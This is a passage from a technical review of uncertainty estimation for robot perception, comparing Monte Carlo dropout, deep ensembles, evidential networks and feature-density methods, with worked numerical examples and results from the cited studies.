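With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 20% and 0.20 at a rate of 50%. A designer can thus quadruple the "epistemic" variance by changing only the dropout rate. The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in their labels, so more data would not reduce the variance.

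The variance also grows with the square of the output. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same effect in small nonlinear networks, and they link it to the laser-equipped robot described earlier, whose dropout variances grew with the predicted distance. The effect also casts doubt on the Prius result, because the inverse turning radius is near zero on a straight road and large in a tight turn. The higher variance in tight turns could therefore come from the size of the output rather than the shortage of data. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

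Their formula describes a network without an input, so it cannot show how uncertainty changes between familiar and unfamiliar images. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on curves with a gap in the training data. The uncertainty estimates of a Gaussian process and a fully Bayesian neural network rose inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout variance stayed nearly constant everywhere. It also failed to rise on a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the data, even where the dropout network made large errors. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts restored much of the missing uncertainty, but that amounts to training an ensemble.

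The networks in the one-dimensional tests had two hidden layers of 32 units. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide networks had four or five layers of 1,024 units, and their spread did grow with distance from the data. Kendall and Gal found that the dropout variance of their vision networks fell as the training set grew. Dropout can therefore respond to missing data, but this depends on the network and has to be checked each time.

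Two established methods respond to the complaint about the dropout rate. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) has the network learn the rate during training, so that the uncertainty can adapt as data accumulate. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) proposes adjusting the rate after training, using held-out data. Both can correct a spread that is too large or too small overall. Neither directly addresses a spread that is the same for a familiar corridor and for one with a cone in it, because the rate is set for the whole network rather than for each image. This problem would also go undetected if the held-out images showed only corridors without cones.

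### Comparing dropout, ensembles and direct estimates

Chugh and Dorn compared dropout with deep ensembles in a network that predicts where a car on a motorway will be over the next five seconds. The network uses the recorded motion of the car and its neighbours, not camera images. The ensemble reduced the average position error from 0.56 m to 0.44 m, while dropout reduced it only to 0.54 m. The ensemble's mean predicted variance was also smaller, at 0.75 m² against 1.32 m². But its uncertainty was no better a guide to which predictions would be wrong, as the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.34 for dropout.

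Ataei and Dhiman tested a wider range of methods, including anchored ensembles. Ordinary weight decay pulls every network's weights towards zero, whereas an anchored ensemble pulls each network's weights towards its own anchor, a set of random weights drawn from the prior. In the two-weight example, each network's b stays at its anchor value because the data do not constrain it. The five values of b are then a sample from the prior, which for b is also the correct posterior, so the networks still disagree about the cone.

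Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, first used a one-dimensional curve with 513 noisy training points in two stretches, and test points both inside those stretches and outside them. They also included a direct estimate, for which a second network learns to predict the errors of the first. Their calibration error compares how often the true values fall within each predicted range with how often they should, and zero is perfect:

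| Method | Inside the data | Outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Direct estimate | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| DADEE (anchored + direct) | 0.066 | 0.080 |

Among the single methods, the anchored ensemble did best outside the training data and the direct estimate did best inside it. The variance formula explains much of this. With many training points, the networks' disagreement about the mean nearly vanishes, even though the labels remain noisy. The direct estimate captures that noise but has no errors to learn from outside the training data. DADEE adds the two estimates to get the total variance, using a separately trained network for the aleatoric term. That network learns from errors on the same examples that trained the ensemble, so a large ensemble that memorised its labels would leave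 it almost no errors to learn from.

Ataei and Dhiman then simulated a wheeled robot circling a couch in a room while it learned how its movements respond to commands. The controller chose commands that would keep the robot clear of the couch and walls with a required probability. At a required probability of 90%, the controller failed in 0.3% of the relevant steps with DADEE, 0.4% with the anchored ensemble, 0.9% with the direct estimate and 3.7% with dropout. When it ignored uncertainty, it failed in 24.2%. At requirements of 60% and 70%, the anchored ensemble failed slightly less often than DADEE. The controller had the obstacles' locations, so the experiment supports using anchored ensembles to estimate uncertainty about motion but did not test whether they can detect an unseen obstacle in an image.

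### The cost of repeated runs

Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process a 640-by-480 image on a desktop graphics card. Running it 50 times with dropout often made it 50 times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 7.5 m in that time. Newer processors shorten each run, but the factor of 50 comes from the number of runs.

Because the runs do not depend on each other, a computer could do them all at once with no extra delay, as Gal and Ghahramani point out. Kendall and Gal found this difficult because their network filled the graphics card's memory. Using dropout only in the last few layers takes much less computation, since the earlier layers then need to run only once. If the last layers account for 5% of the computation, fifty runs take 0.95 + 50 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as much computation as one. The drawback, according to the appendix to *Dropout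 as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), is that the method treats the earlier weights as fixed and only the later ones as uncertain. Dropout in the last layers therefore cannot reveal that the early filters do not respond to a cone.

More dropout runs do not always give better results. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of methods for yes-or-no predictions, used 200 runs and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Even 50 may be too many for a small robot. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which deals with embedded computers, describes the overhead as potentially significant. *ELLIPSE* (2026), on predicting a robot's waypoints, rejects both dropout and ensembles because repeated runs take too long for real-time use. The overhead is much lower for small networks. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*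 (Li, Ouermi and colleagues, 2025) reports minimal overhead from dropout in a network that predicts how particles move in a fluid.

An ensemble usually needs fewer runs than dropout, but the robot has to store every network. Five networks take five times the memory of one, and five times the computation if they run in turn. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, a five-member ensemble took roughly four times as long as a dropout model to process an image. Training also takes longer. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of car bumpers, reports about 2.6 hours for one dropout model and about 10 hours for ten ensemble members. The ensemble trained on a faster graphics card, so the gap would be wider on the same hardware. Training time matters less for a robot than running time, because training happens before the robot sets off.

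The appendix on dropout also suggests a compromise in which a fast model handles most inputs and a slower one takes over when the fast model's uncertainty is high. This would save time in familiar corridors. It would fail at the cone if the fast model made a wrong prediction with low uncertainty, because the slower model would not run.

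## Estimating epistemic uncertainty in a single pass

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces an image every 33 milliseconds. If a navigation network takes 20 milliseconds per image, running it five times on each image takes 100 milliseconds, so the robot must skip two of every three images. The same processor often also has to plan paths and track the robot's position.

A single-pass method estimates epistemic uncertainty by running one network once. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), such a method took about 270 milliseconds per image, no longer than an ordinary network. An ensemble took 876 milliseconds, and five dropout runs took 1,577. Some single-pass methods train the network to output a measure of the evidence for its prediction. Others compare the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images.

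### Counting evidence for each class

An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over many possible sets, so a broad distribution can indicate that the probabilities themselves are doubtful. For K classes, the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with outputs eₖ that cannot be negative and call them evidence. The Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1, and S is their sum. The probability of class k and the overall uncertainty u are then

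pₖ = αₖ / S and u = K / S.

With no evidence at all, S equals K and u is 1. Suppose a network has to label parts of an image as floor, wall or person:

| Part of the image | Evidence (floor, wall, person) | Probabilities | Spread of the floor probability | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain floor | 72, 0, 0 | 97%, 1%, 1% | 2 points | 0.04 |
| Reflection of a wall in the floor | 36, 36, 0 | 49%, 49%, 1% | 6 points | 0.04 |
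| Traffic cone | 1, 1, 0 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 20 points | 0.60 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the floor probability under the Dirichlet distribution. Floor and wall are equally likely for both the reflection and the cone, but the reflection has plenty of evidence for each class and the cone has hardly any. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) treats conflicting evidence as aleatoric uncertainty and scarce evidence as epistemic.

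Nobody labels the training images with amounts of evidence. Sensoy and colleagues use the expected squared error, which for one example is

Σ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)],

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the plain floor, this loss falls from 0.83 with no evidence to 0.002 with 72 units for "floor", so training increases the evidence. A second term penalises evidence for the wrong classes. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

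This penalty also affects ambiguous images. Suppose half of the images with such a reflection are labelled "floor" and half "wall". Without the penalty, 36 units of evidence for each of these two classes give a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.83 for no evidence. With the penalty at full weight, the total loss is lowest at about a quarter of a unit for each, where u is 0.86, so the reflection would look even less familiar than the cone in the table. Whether the network can tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones therefore depends on the weight its designers give the penalty.

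Sensoy and colleagues tested their evidential network on a handwritten "1" that they gradually rotated. An ordinary network confidently classified it as a 2 at rotations between 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty increased sharply after about 50 degrees. A similar increase in uncertainty for an image of a cone would be useful, but the training loss doesn't require it, because no training image contains a cone.

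### Evidence for steering angles

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extends the idea to numerical predictions. A steering network of this type has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the mean and variance of the steering angle. The predicted angle is γ, and the two uncertainties are

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1) and epistemic variance = β/((α − 1)ν).

The output ν acts like a count of imaginary earlier measurements of the mean. If the aleatoric variance is 4 and ν is 10, the epistemic variance is 0.4, the same as for the five networks in the familiar corridor. If ν is instead 0.04, the epistemic variance is 100, the same as when the five networks disagreed about the cone. A single run could therefore replace the ensemble if the network learned to output the correct ν.

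### The dispute over evidential uncertainty

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the training labels do not determine ν. The loss measures how well the labels fit a bell-shaped curve called a t-distribution, whose squared width is β(1 + ν)/(αν). Different outputs can produce exactly the same curve:

| α | β | ν | Squared width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
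|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4 |

The two uncertainties have swapped values between the rows, yet every steering label fits both rows equally well. The loss also penalizes evidence in proportion to the size of the error, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because whatever the data, training could reduce the penalty by moving ν towards zero while keeping the curve unchanged.

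In practice, the method often gives sensible results. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on noisy points from a cubic curve between −4 and 4, and the epistemic estimate was large outside that range. They traced this to the speed of learning, since early errors lowered ν where a network fitted the curve slowly, and ν then stayed low. The aleatoric estimate was wrong even inside the range, peaking at a standard deviation of about 0.7 when the true value was 3.

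They then repeated an earlier test on 27,000 indoor images with measured depths. The epistemic estimate was almost the same as the width of the t-distribution, which is close to what a plain variance output learns. With longer training, a plain variance output became less well calibrated but better at separating the indoor images from unfamiliar ones. This suggests that a variance output can sometimes respond to unfamiliar scenes, but the loss does not guarantee that it will.

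Evidential classifiers have a similar problem. If the loss depends only on the averaged class probabilities, the parameters (2, 2, 1) and (200, 200, 100) give the same loss, because both average to 40%, 40% and 20%. If the loss averages the error over the whole distribution, as Sensoy and colleagues' does, more evidence can keep reducing the variance term. Without a penalty, the network then tends towards complete certainty.

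*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compares the epistemic uncertainty estimated by evidential networks with a reference. The reference was the spread of predictions from ordinary networks, each trained on one of 100 fresh data sets for a simple yes-or-no task. Evidential networks did not reproduce this spread with either type of loss. When the loss used averaged probabilities, 40 networks trained on the same data gave widely varying evidence. When it averaged the error, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty made training more stable, but the estimates still differed from the reference, especially where there were no data. The weight of the penalty fixed the total uncertainty across the training examples, which Jürgens and colleagues call an "uncertainty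 budget".

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that the estimated epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. They conclude that evidential methods can work well on practical tasks despite measuring uncertainty poorly. They also conclude that including uncertainty about the network's weights would improve these methods but require more computation.

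The critics also defend the approach. Meinert and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty has no true value to compare an estimate with. They argue that if a robot only needs to know when to hand control to a person, the exact number matters less, and a method that needs no unfamiliar images for training is still valuable. Jürgens and colleagues likewise note that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty.

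This defence is reasonable for a robot that stops when the variance exceeds a threshold, but it is less helpful for a planner that converts the variance into a safety distance. Even a threshold works only if images with the cone get a higher variance than images of the ordinary corridor. The training loss does not ensure this, so it has to be tested. Jürgens and colleagues suspect that evidential scores succeed when they reflect how common an image's features are in the training data, which can also be measured directly.

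### Measuring how familiar the features are

Before its last layer, a convolutional network has turned the image into a list of numbers called features. A feature-density method records the features of the training images and checks whether those of a new image lie among them. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, with some constraints on its layers.
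2. Run it once on every training image and record the features.
3. For each class, calculate the mean and covariance of the features, which define a multidimensional bell curve.
4. For a new image, add up the heights of these curves at its features, weighting each class by its frequency.

A low total density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, in which case neither the ordinary class probabilities nor their entropy is reliable. If the density is high, the entropy estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

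The density drops very quickly with distance. For a single class whose features have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the logarithm of the density falls by half the squared distance from the mean, so features 5 units away have about 1/163,000 the density of features 1 unit away.

*probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, describes an older method, DUQ, which uses the distance to the centre of each class. Mukhoti and colleagues object that an ambiguous image lies between two centres, so it can seem far from both and be mistaken for an unfamiliar one. To test whether feature density avoids this problem, they used different methods to choose the handwritten digits a classifier would learn from. The pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 digits when feature density guided the choice, but never exceeded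 about 50% when the entropy of the class probabilities did.

Mukhoti and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using the ROC area:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Entropy of one network | Ensemble disagreement | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs and CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
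| ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-O photographs | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Feature density, which uses a single network, did as well as the ensemble. All three scores did badly on ImageNet-O, which contains unfamiliar objects selected because classifiers mistake them for familiar ones. An unseen obstacle that looks like part of the corridor would pose a similar problem.

Fitting a bell curve to each class doesn't work for a steering network, which has no classes. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead places a Gaussian process on the network's features. The Gaussian process can predict class labels or numbers, and its uncertainty returns to a high preset level far from the training features. On small photographs, the system was 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

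### When a new object produces familiar features

A network may not keep information that doesn't help with its training task. If a steering network's features represent only the line between the wall and the floor, an image with a cone has nearly the same features as one without, so its density is also high. This failure is called feature collapse.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate feature collapse with two classes of points on a plane. An unconstrained network learned to separate the classes by mapping the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes was mapped to the same place as one of them. No density estimate fitted afterwards could have detected that point, because the mapping had removed the information that distinguished it from the class.

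The usual remedy is to make distances between features roughly follow distances between images. For any two images x₁ and x₂ with features f(x₁) and f(x₂), the network should satisfy

L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ U · d(x₁, x₂),

where d is a distance and L and U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different images from collapsing onto the same features. The upper limit prevents tiny changes in an image from causing large changes in its features.

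Two design choices encourage the network to preserve distances between inputs. A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output g(x), which gives the original information a direct path forward. Spectral normalisation scales the weights to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. If g multiplies distances by at most 0.5, a block with a residual connection multiplies the distance between two inputs by 0.5 to 1.5. After ten such blocks, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1% of the original distance. Layers that shrink the image can weaken the guarantee further. Reversible networks can provide a firm guarantee, but van Amersfoort and colleagues note that they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

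In their tests on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the area under the ROC curve rose with the constraints from 0.50 to 0.96 for one method and from 0.88 to 0.96 for another. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the constraints may not account for the whole improvement.

The constraints do not solve the problem of the repainted corridor. If d compares pixels, the lower limit guarantees more separation for the harmless paint than for the dangerous cone. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* calculates a density for each pixel, which at least prevents the rest of the corridor from diluting the cone's score. But *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (2022) cites a comparison in which single-pass methods were less reliable than Bayesian ones on unfamiliar data and in segmentation.

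*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) combines the two approaches by adding feature density and spectral normalisation to an evidential classifier. The evidence then no longer depends only on what the network learns about unfamiliar images from the loss.

### OCCUQ: feature density in a 3D map

*OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns et al., 2025) applies feature density to a network that builds a 3D map of a car's surroundings from six cameras. The map has 200 × 200 × 16 cells, each half a metre wide. The network assigns each cell to one of 17 classes, including "unoccupied".

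The team kept most of an existing network, SurroundOcc, but replaced its final part with five small layers that use residual connections and spectral normalisation. These layers produce 32 features for each cell. After training, the team fitted one bell curve to the features of each class, using up to 200 million cells per class. In use, each cell receives a class, an aleatoric estimate from the entropy, and an epistemic estimate from the density of its features under the fitted curves.

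For the main test, the team took street scenes from the nuScenes data set and added five kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and missing cameras, at three levels of severity. They averaged the uncertainty over each scene and measured how well it separated corrupted from clean scenes. In another test, they corrupted only the front camera and looked at uncertainty by region:

| Method | ROC area, whole scene | ROC area, front camera only | Time per scene | Memory |
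|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | 0.63 | 0.51 | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Ensemble of five | 0.70 | 0.55 | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
| OCCUQ | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 6 m in 0.45 seconds and 29 m in 2.11 seconds, so OCCUQ has a clear practical advantage over the ensemble. It also detected corrupted scenes better. However, the comparison does not show that density is a better measure than disagreement, because the team scored dropout and the ensemble by their total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part.

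Removing the residual connections from the five final layers lowered the scene-level ROC area from 0.80 to 0.67. Using a coarse grid of 20 × 20 × 2 cells lowered it to 0.58. The team suggests that small cells help because each is less likely to contain a mixture of things.

The weak result for a single damaged camera is more relevant to unseen obstacles than the result for fog, because an obstacle also affects only part of the input. Heidrich and colleagues give examples from a construction site in which their method's uncertainty was high around traffic cones and rare signs, while the other methods responded little. They did not measure how often this happens. No available data set marked unfamiliar objects cell by cell, and they call for one.

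### Adding an estimate to a trained robot policy

A vision-language-action policy is a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Training a second one just to measure how much the two disagree takes a lot of computation. Two methods from 2026 estimate epistemic uncertainty from an already trained policy. Both were tested on robot arms handling objects, not on navigation.

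Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compare a new observation with those in the training demonstrations, using features from inside the policy. The similarity of two feature lists a distance d apart is k = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets the scale. With only one training observation, the uncertainty would be

u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ),

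where λ is a small constant. For λ = 0.001, u is 0.001 at the training observation itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. With many training observations, the formula uses a matrix to account for their similarity to each other. Fitting it requires no labels and does not change the policy's actions.

The team tested this on SmolVLA, a comparatively small policy, in simulated household tasks. One version uses features from the part of the policy that processes images and language, and another uses features from the part that generates actions. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the first version, 8.9 minutes with the second, and 38.8 minutes with an estimate based on the disagreement between two policies.

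Both versions ranked tasks by difficulty about as well as the two policies' disagreement did. Counting the demonstrations of each task worked at least as well, so this test mainly measures how well a method identifies the tasks covered in training. Within a single task, the scores predicted failure only slightly better than chance, with ROC areas of 0.57 and 0.61, against 0.55 for the policies' disagreement. Much of the variation came from random differences between repeated attempts.

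Deliberate changes to the scene gave a clearer test. When the team moved another object next to the target, the two versions separated the changed scenes from the originals with ROC areas of 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.65 for disagreement. But unfamiliar images were not always dangerous, since mild image noise raised the score based on the wrist camera without reducing the policy's success. The method also leaves the policy's features unchanged and adds no constraint to keep them from collapsing.

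Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to a policy's weights and measure how much its planned movements vary. They build each change from two narrow matrices so that it takes little memory to store. They run the original policy and four altered copies with the same random input, so that only the weights differ. The robot follows the original policy's planned movements. The method needs no further training, but each estimate takes five runs, so it is not single-pass.

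In 6,000 simulated attempts with changed positions, surroundings or objects, the method predicted failure with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.87. Varying the policy's random input instead of its weights gave 0.81. With only one altered copy, the method still reached 0.85, so two runs give most of its benefit.

Lee and Har also trained a real robot arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black one. Over 50 attempts, 20 of which failed, their method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. A novelty detector, which only scored how unusual the policy's internal features were, reached 0.95. The same detector averaged 0.74 in the simulations. It may have done better on the real arm because unfamiliarity and failure coincide more often when a robot has a single task.

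The strength of the weight changes needs tuning, like the dropout rate. In preliminary tests on the real arm, a strength of 0.1 gave an ROC area of 0.75, while 0.3 gave 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the strength using 30 attempts with the green cup, including 10 failures. Collecting failures is relatively safe when an arm misses a cup, but a mobile robot might have to drive into obstacles.

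## How the two estimates respond to unfamiliar scenes and objects

When a robot leaves the surroundings it trained in, its epistemic estimate should rise and its aleatoric estimate should stay roughly the same. The usual evidence for this is an experiment in which Kendall and Gal took networks trained on outdoor scenes and tested them on photographs of rooms. The results matched the expectation in one of their two tasks, but in the other both estimates rose.

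### Outdoor networks in indoor scenes

Kendall and Gal trained a depth network on Make3D, the outdoor photographs described earlier, and a segmentation network on CamVid, a set of street scenes. They also trained versions on fewer of the images, down to a quarter. They tested each network on new images from its own training collection and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout.

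The values below are averages over all pixels. For depth, both estimates are variances. For segmentation, the aleatoric estimate is an entropy and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the class scores, reported in thousandths.

| Task | Training images | Test images | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
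| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

For the depth network with the full training set, moving indoors raised the epistemic variance by 75% and lowered the aleatoric variance by 5%. Kendall and Gal conclude that epistemic uncertainty increases on images unlike the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty does not. The segmentation results contradict the claim about aleatoric uncertainty, because that estimate more than doubled while the epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold.

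An epistemic estimate is also hard to interpret on its own. The depth network trained on a quarter of the data had a higher epistemic variance on familiar outdoor images (7.73) than the network trained on all of it had on unfamiliar indoor images (4.87). A warning threshold chosen for one network can therefore be useless for another of the same design.

Adding outdoor training images cut the depth network's epistemic variance on indoor images from 15.0 to 4.87, although none of the added images showed a room. The network may have learned something from them that applies indoors, such as how perspective works, or it may only have become more confident. The table gives no depth errors for the indoor images, so it doesn't show which happened. For segmentation, adding street scenes slightly raised the epistemic uncertainty on indoor images.

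The rise for depth may even be understated. Make3D has no labels beyond 70 m, and those distances account for most of the epistemic estimate outdoors but do not occur in a room. Verdoja and Kyrki also showed that dropout variance tends to grow with the size of the output, so the short distances indoors tend to lower it.

### Why the aleatoric estimate moves

On unfamiliar images, a network's variance output depends on how the network extrapolates from its training data. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on a wavy curve whose noise grew steadily with the input. They trained several kinds of network on inputs from 0 to 10 and examined the predictions from 10 to 15. In that range, the aleatoric estimate kept rising in an ordinary network with a variance output but went flat in an ensemble of five such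 networks, and the training data supported both continuations equally well.

In a segmentation network, the aleatoric estimate is usually an entropy, which can also rise because the network's filters respond weakly to an unfamiliar surface. Suppose a stretch of road produces scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three classes. The softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.7%, and the entropy is 0.04 bits. An unfamiliar carpet may produce scores of 2, 1 and 1, for an entropy of 1.4 bits. The carpet is clearly visible and a person could label it at once, but the estimate treats the network's uncertainty as noise in the data. If the carpet resembled asphalt, the scores would be far apart and the entropy would be low.

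Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trace the problem to how the aleatoric estimate is defined. It is an average over all the predictions that are plausible given the training data, so it can change when more data rules some of them out. If a collision network has learned nothing relevant to a scene and treats every collision probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy formula assigns 0.72 bits of this to the aleatoric part and 0.28 to the epistemic part, although all of it comes from a lack of relevant training. A robot programmed to stop only when the epistemic part exceeds 0.5 bits would therefore keep driving.

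The epistemic part, which is the mutual information, reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half of the plausible models give a collision a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0. Wimmer and colleagues therefore argue that mutual information measures conflict between predictions better than it measures ignorance. It also depends on where the predictions lie. It is 0.039 bits if they are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.043 bits if they are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, an equally wide range.

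The aleatoric and epistemic parts also add up to a total that cannot exceed 1 bit with two classes, so a high aleatoric part limits how large the epistemic part can be. If a strange object makes every network output 50%, the aleatoric part is the full 1 bit and the epistemic part is zero.

### Why the epistemic estimate can stay low

Networks that agree can all be wrong. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, express this as a sum. For squared errors, the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is

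(variance of the plausible true values) + (their mean − the prediction)².

"Plausible" here means consistent with the data, whatever the network predicts. Suppose the right steering angle in front of a cone is probably near 12°, with a standard deviation of 5°, and the robot steers at 0°. The first term, the variance, is 25, and the second, the squared difference between 12° and 0°, is 144, so the total is 169. If the five networks of an ensemble all steer within a degree of zero, their disagreement may be 0.4. The ensemble cannot estimate the second term, and it estimates the first badly because its members share the same limitations.

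Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods against known answers and found that every method's epistemic estimate followed the first term more closely than it followed the sum.

Some methods produce hardly any disagreement between predictions. *Flipout* draws each weight from a learned bell curve, so the network's output should vary from run to run. When Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori applied it to photographs of faces with ambiguous expressions, the epistemic estimate was zero in every example they examined. They suspect the method suppresses variation too strongly. They had also switched off the prior, which normally keeps the bell curves from shrinking to single values. Another team, discussed below, kept a prior and found Flipout among the better methods.

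Dropout can fail in a similar way. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites earlier findings that dropout networks can make confident predictions on inputs far from the training data. Feature collapse, described in the previous section, causes the same problem in methods that measure familiarity.

The disagreement can also be real but very small. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) paired four methods of estimating aleatoric uncertainty with several for epistemic uncertainty and tested them on medical images. Even on unfamiliar images, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one in every combination that modelled both, so the total added almost no information to the aleatoric estimate. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding it did not help. The shortfall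 was smaller for ensembles than for dropout, probably because ensemble members train independently.

### Do the estimates measure two different things?

A robot could respond differently to noise and to missing knowledge only if the two estimates responded to different causes. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) examined this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* for 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions from which the entropy formula can calculate both estimates. In all twelve, images with a high aleatoric estimate also tended to have a high epistemic one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

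Defenders of the split reply that the true uncertainties may be correlated too. A distant object covers few pixels, which makes it ambiguous, and the training set may contain few examples of it. Correct estimates of both uncertainties would then be high. More generally, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) prove in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that if the true uncertainties are correlated in a data set, valid estimates of them must be as well.

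Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They measured true ambiguity by the disagreement among human labellers and found that its correlation with the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45. They treat this as the unavoidable part of the correlation, far below 0.78. However, errors in the models' epistemic estimates could make the unavoidable part look too small.

A better test changes one kind of uncertainty at a time. De Jong and colleagues trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the available images, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In a second experiment, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric estimate. They used the loss of accuracy as a stand-in for the true change in uncertainty. Ideally, each estimate would have a correlation of 1 with the loss of accuracy in the experiment meant to change it,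 and 0 in the other.

An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave these results:

| Estimate | Correlation when the amount of data changes | Correlation when the label noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.97 | 0.02 (size only) |
| Aleatoric | 0.95 (size only) | 1.00 |

The epistemic estimate passed both tests. The aleatoric estimate responded to noise, as it should, but also changed with the amount of data. The epistemic estimate is the more useful of the two for detecting unseen obstacles, since a rise in it would at least have the right cause. However, the experiment varied the number of familiar images and included no unfamiliar objects. It also compared averages over whole data sets, so it doesn't show whether the split works for a single image.

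On smaller data sets, no method passed every test. Flipout, this time with a prior, had the lowest average error, followed by the ensemble. The other way of splitting the uncertainty, which predicts noise in the class scores as Kendall and Gal do, had a higher average error with each of the four methods tested. Adding label noise raised both its epistemic and aleatoric estimates, and with dropout its epistemic estimate did not fall consistently as the training data grew.

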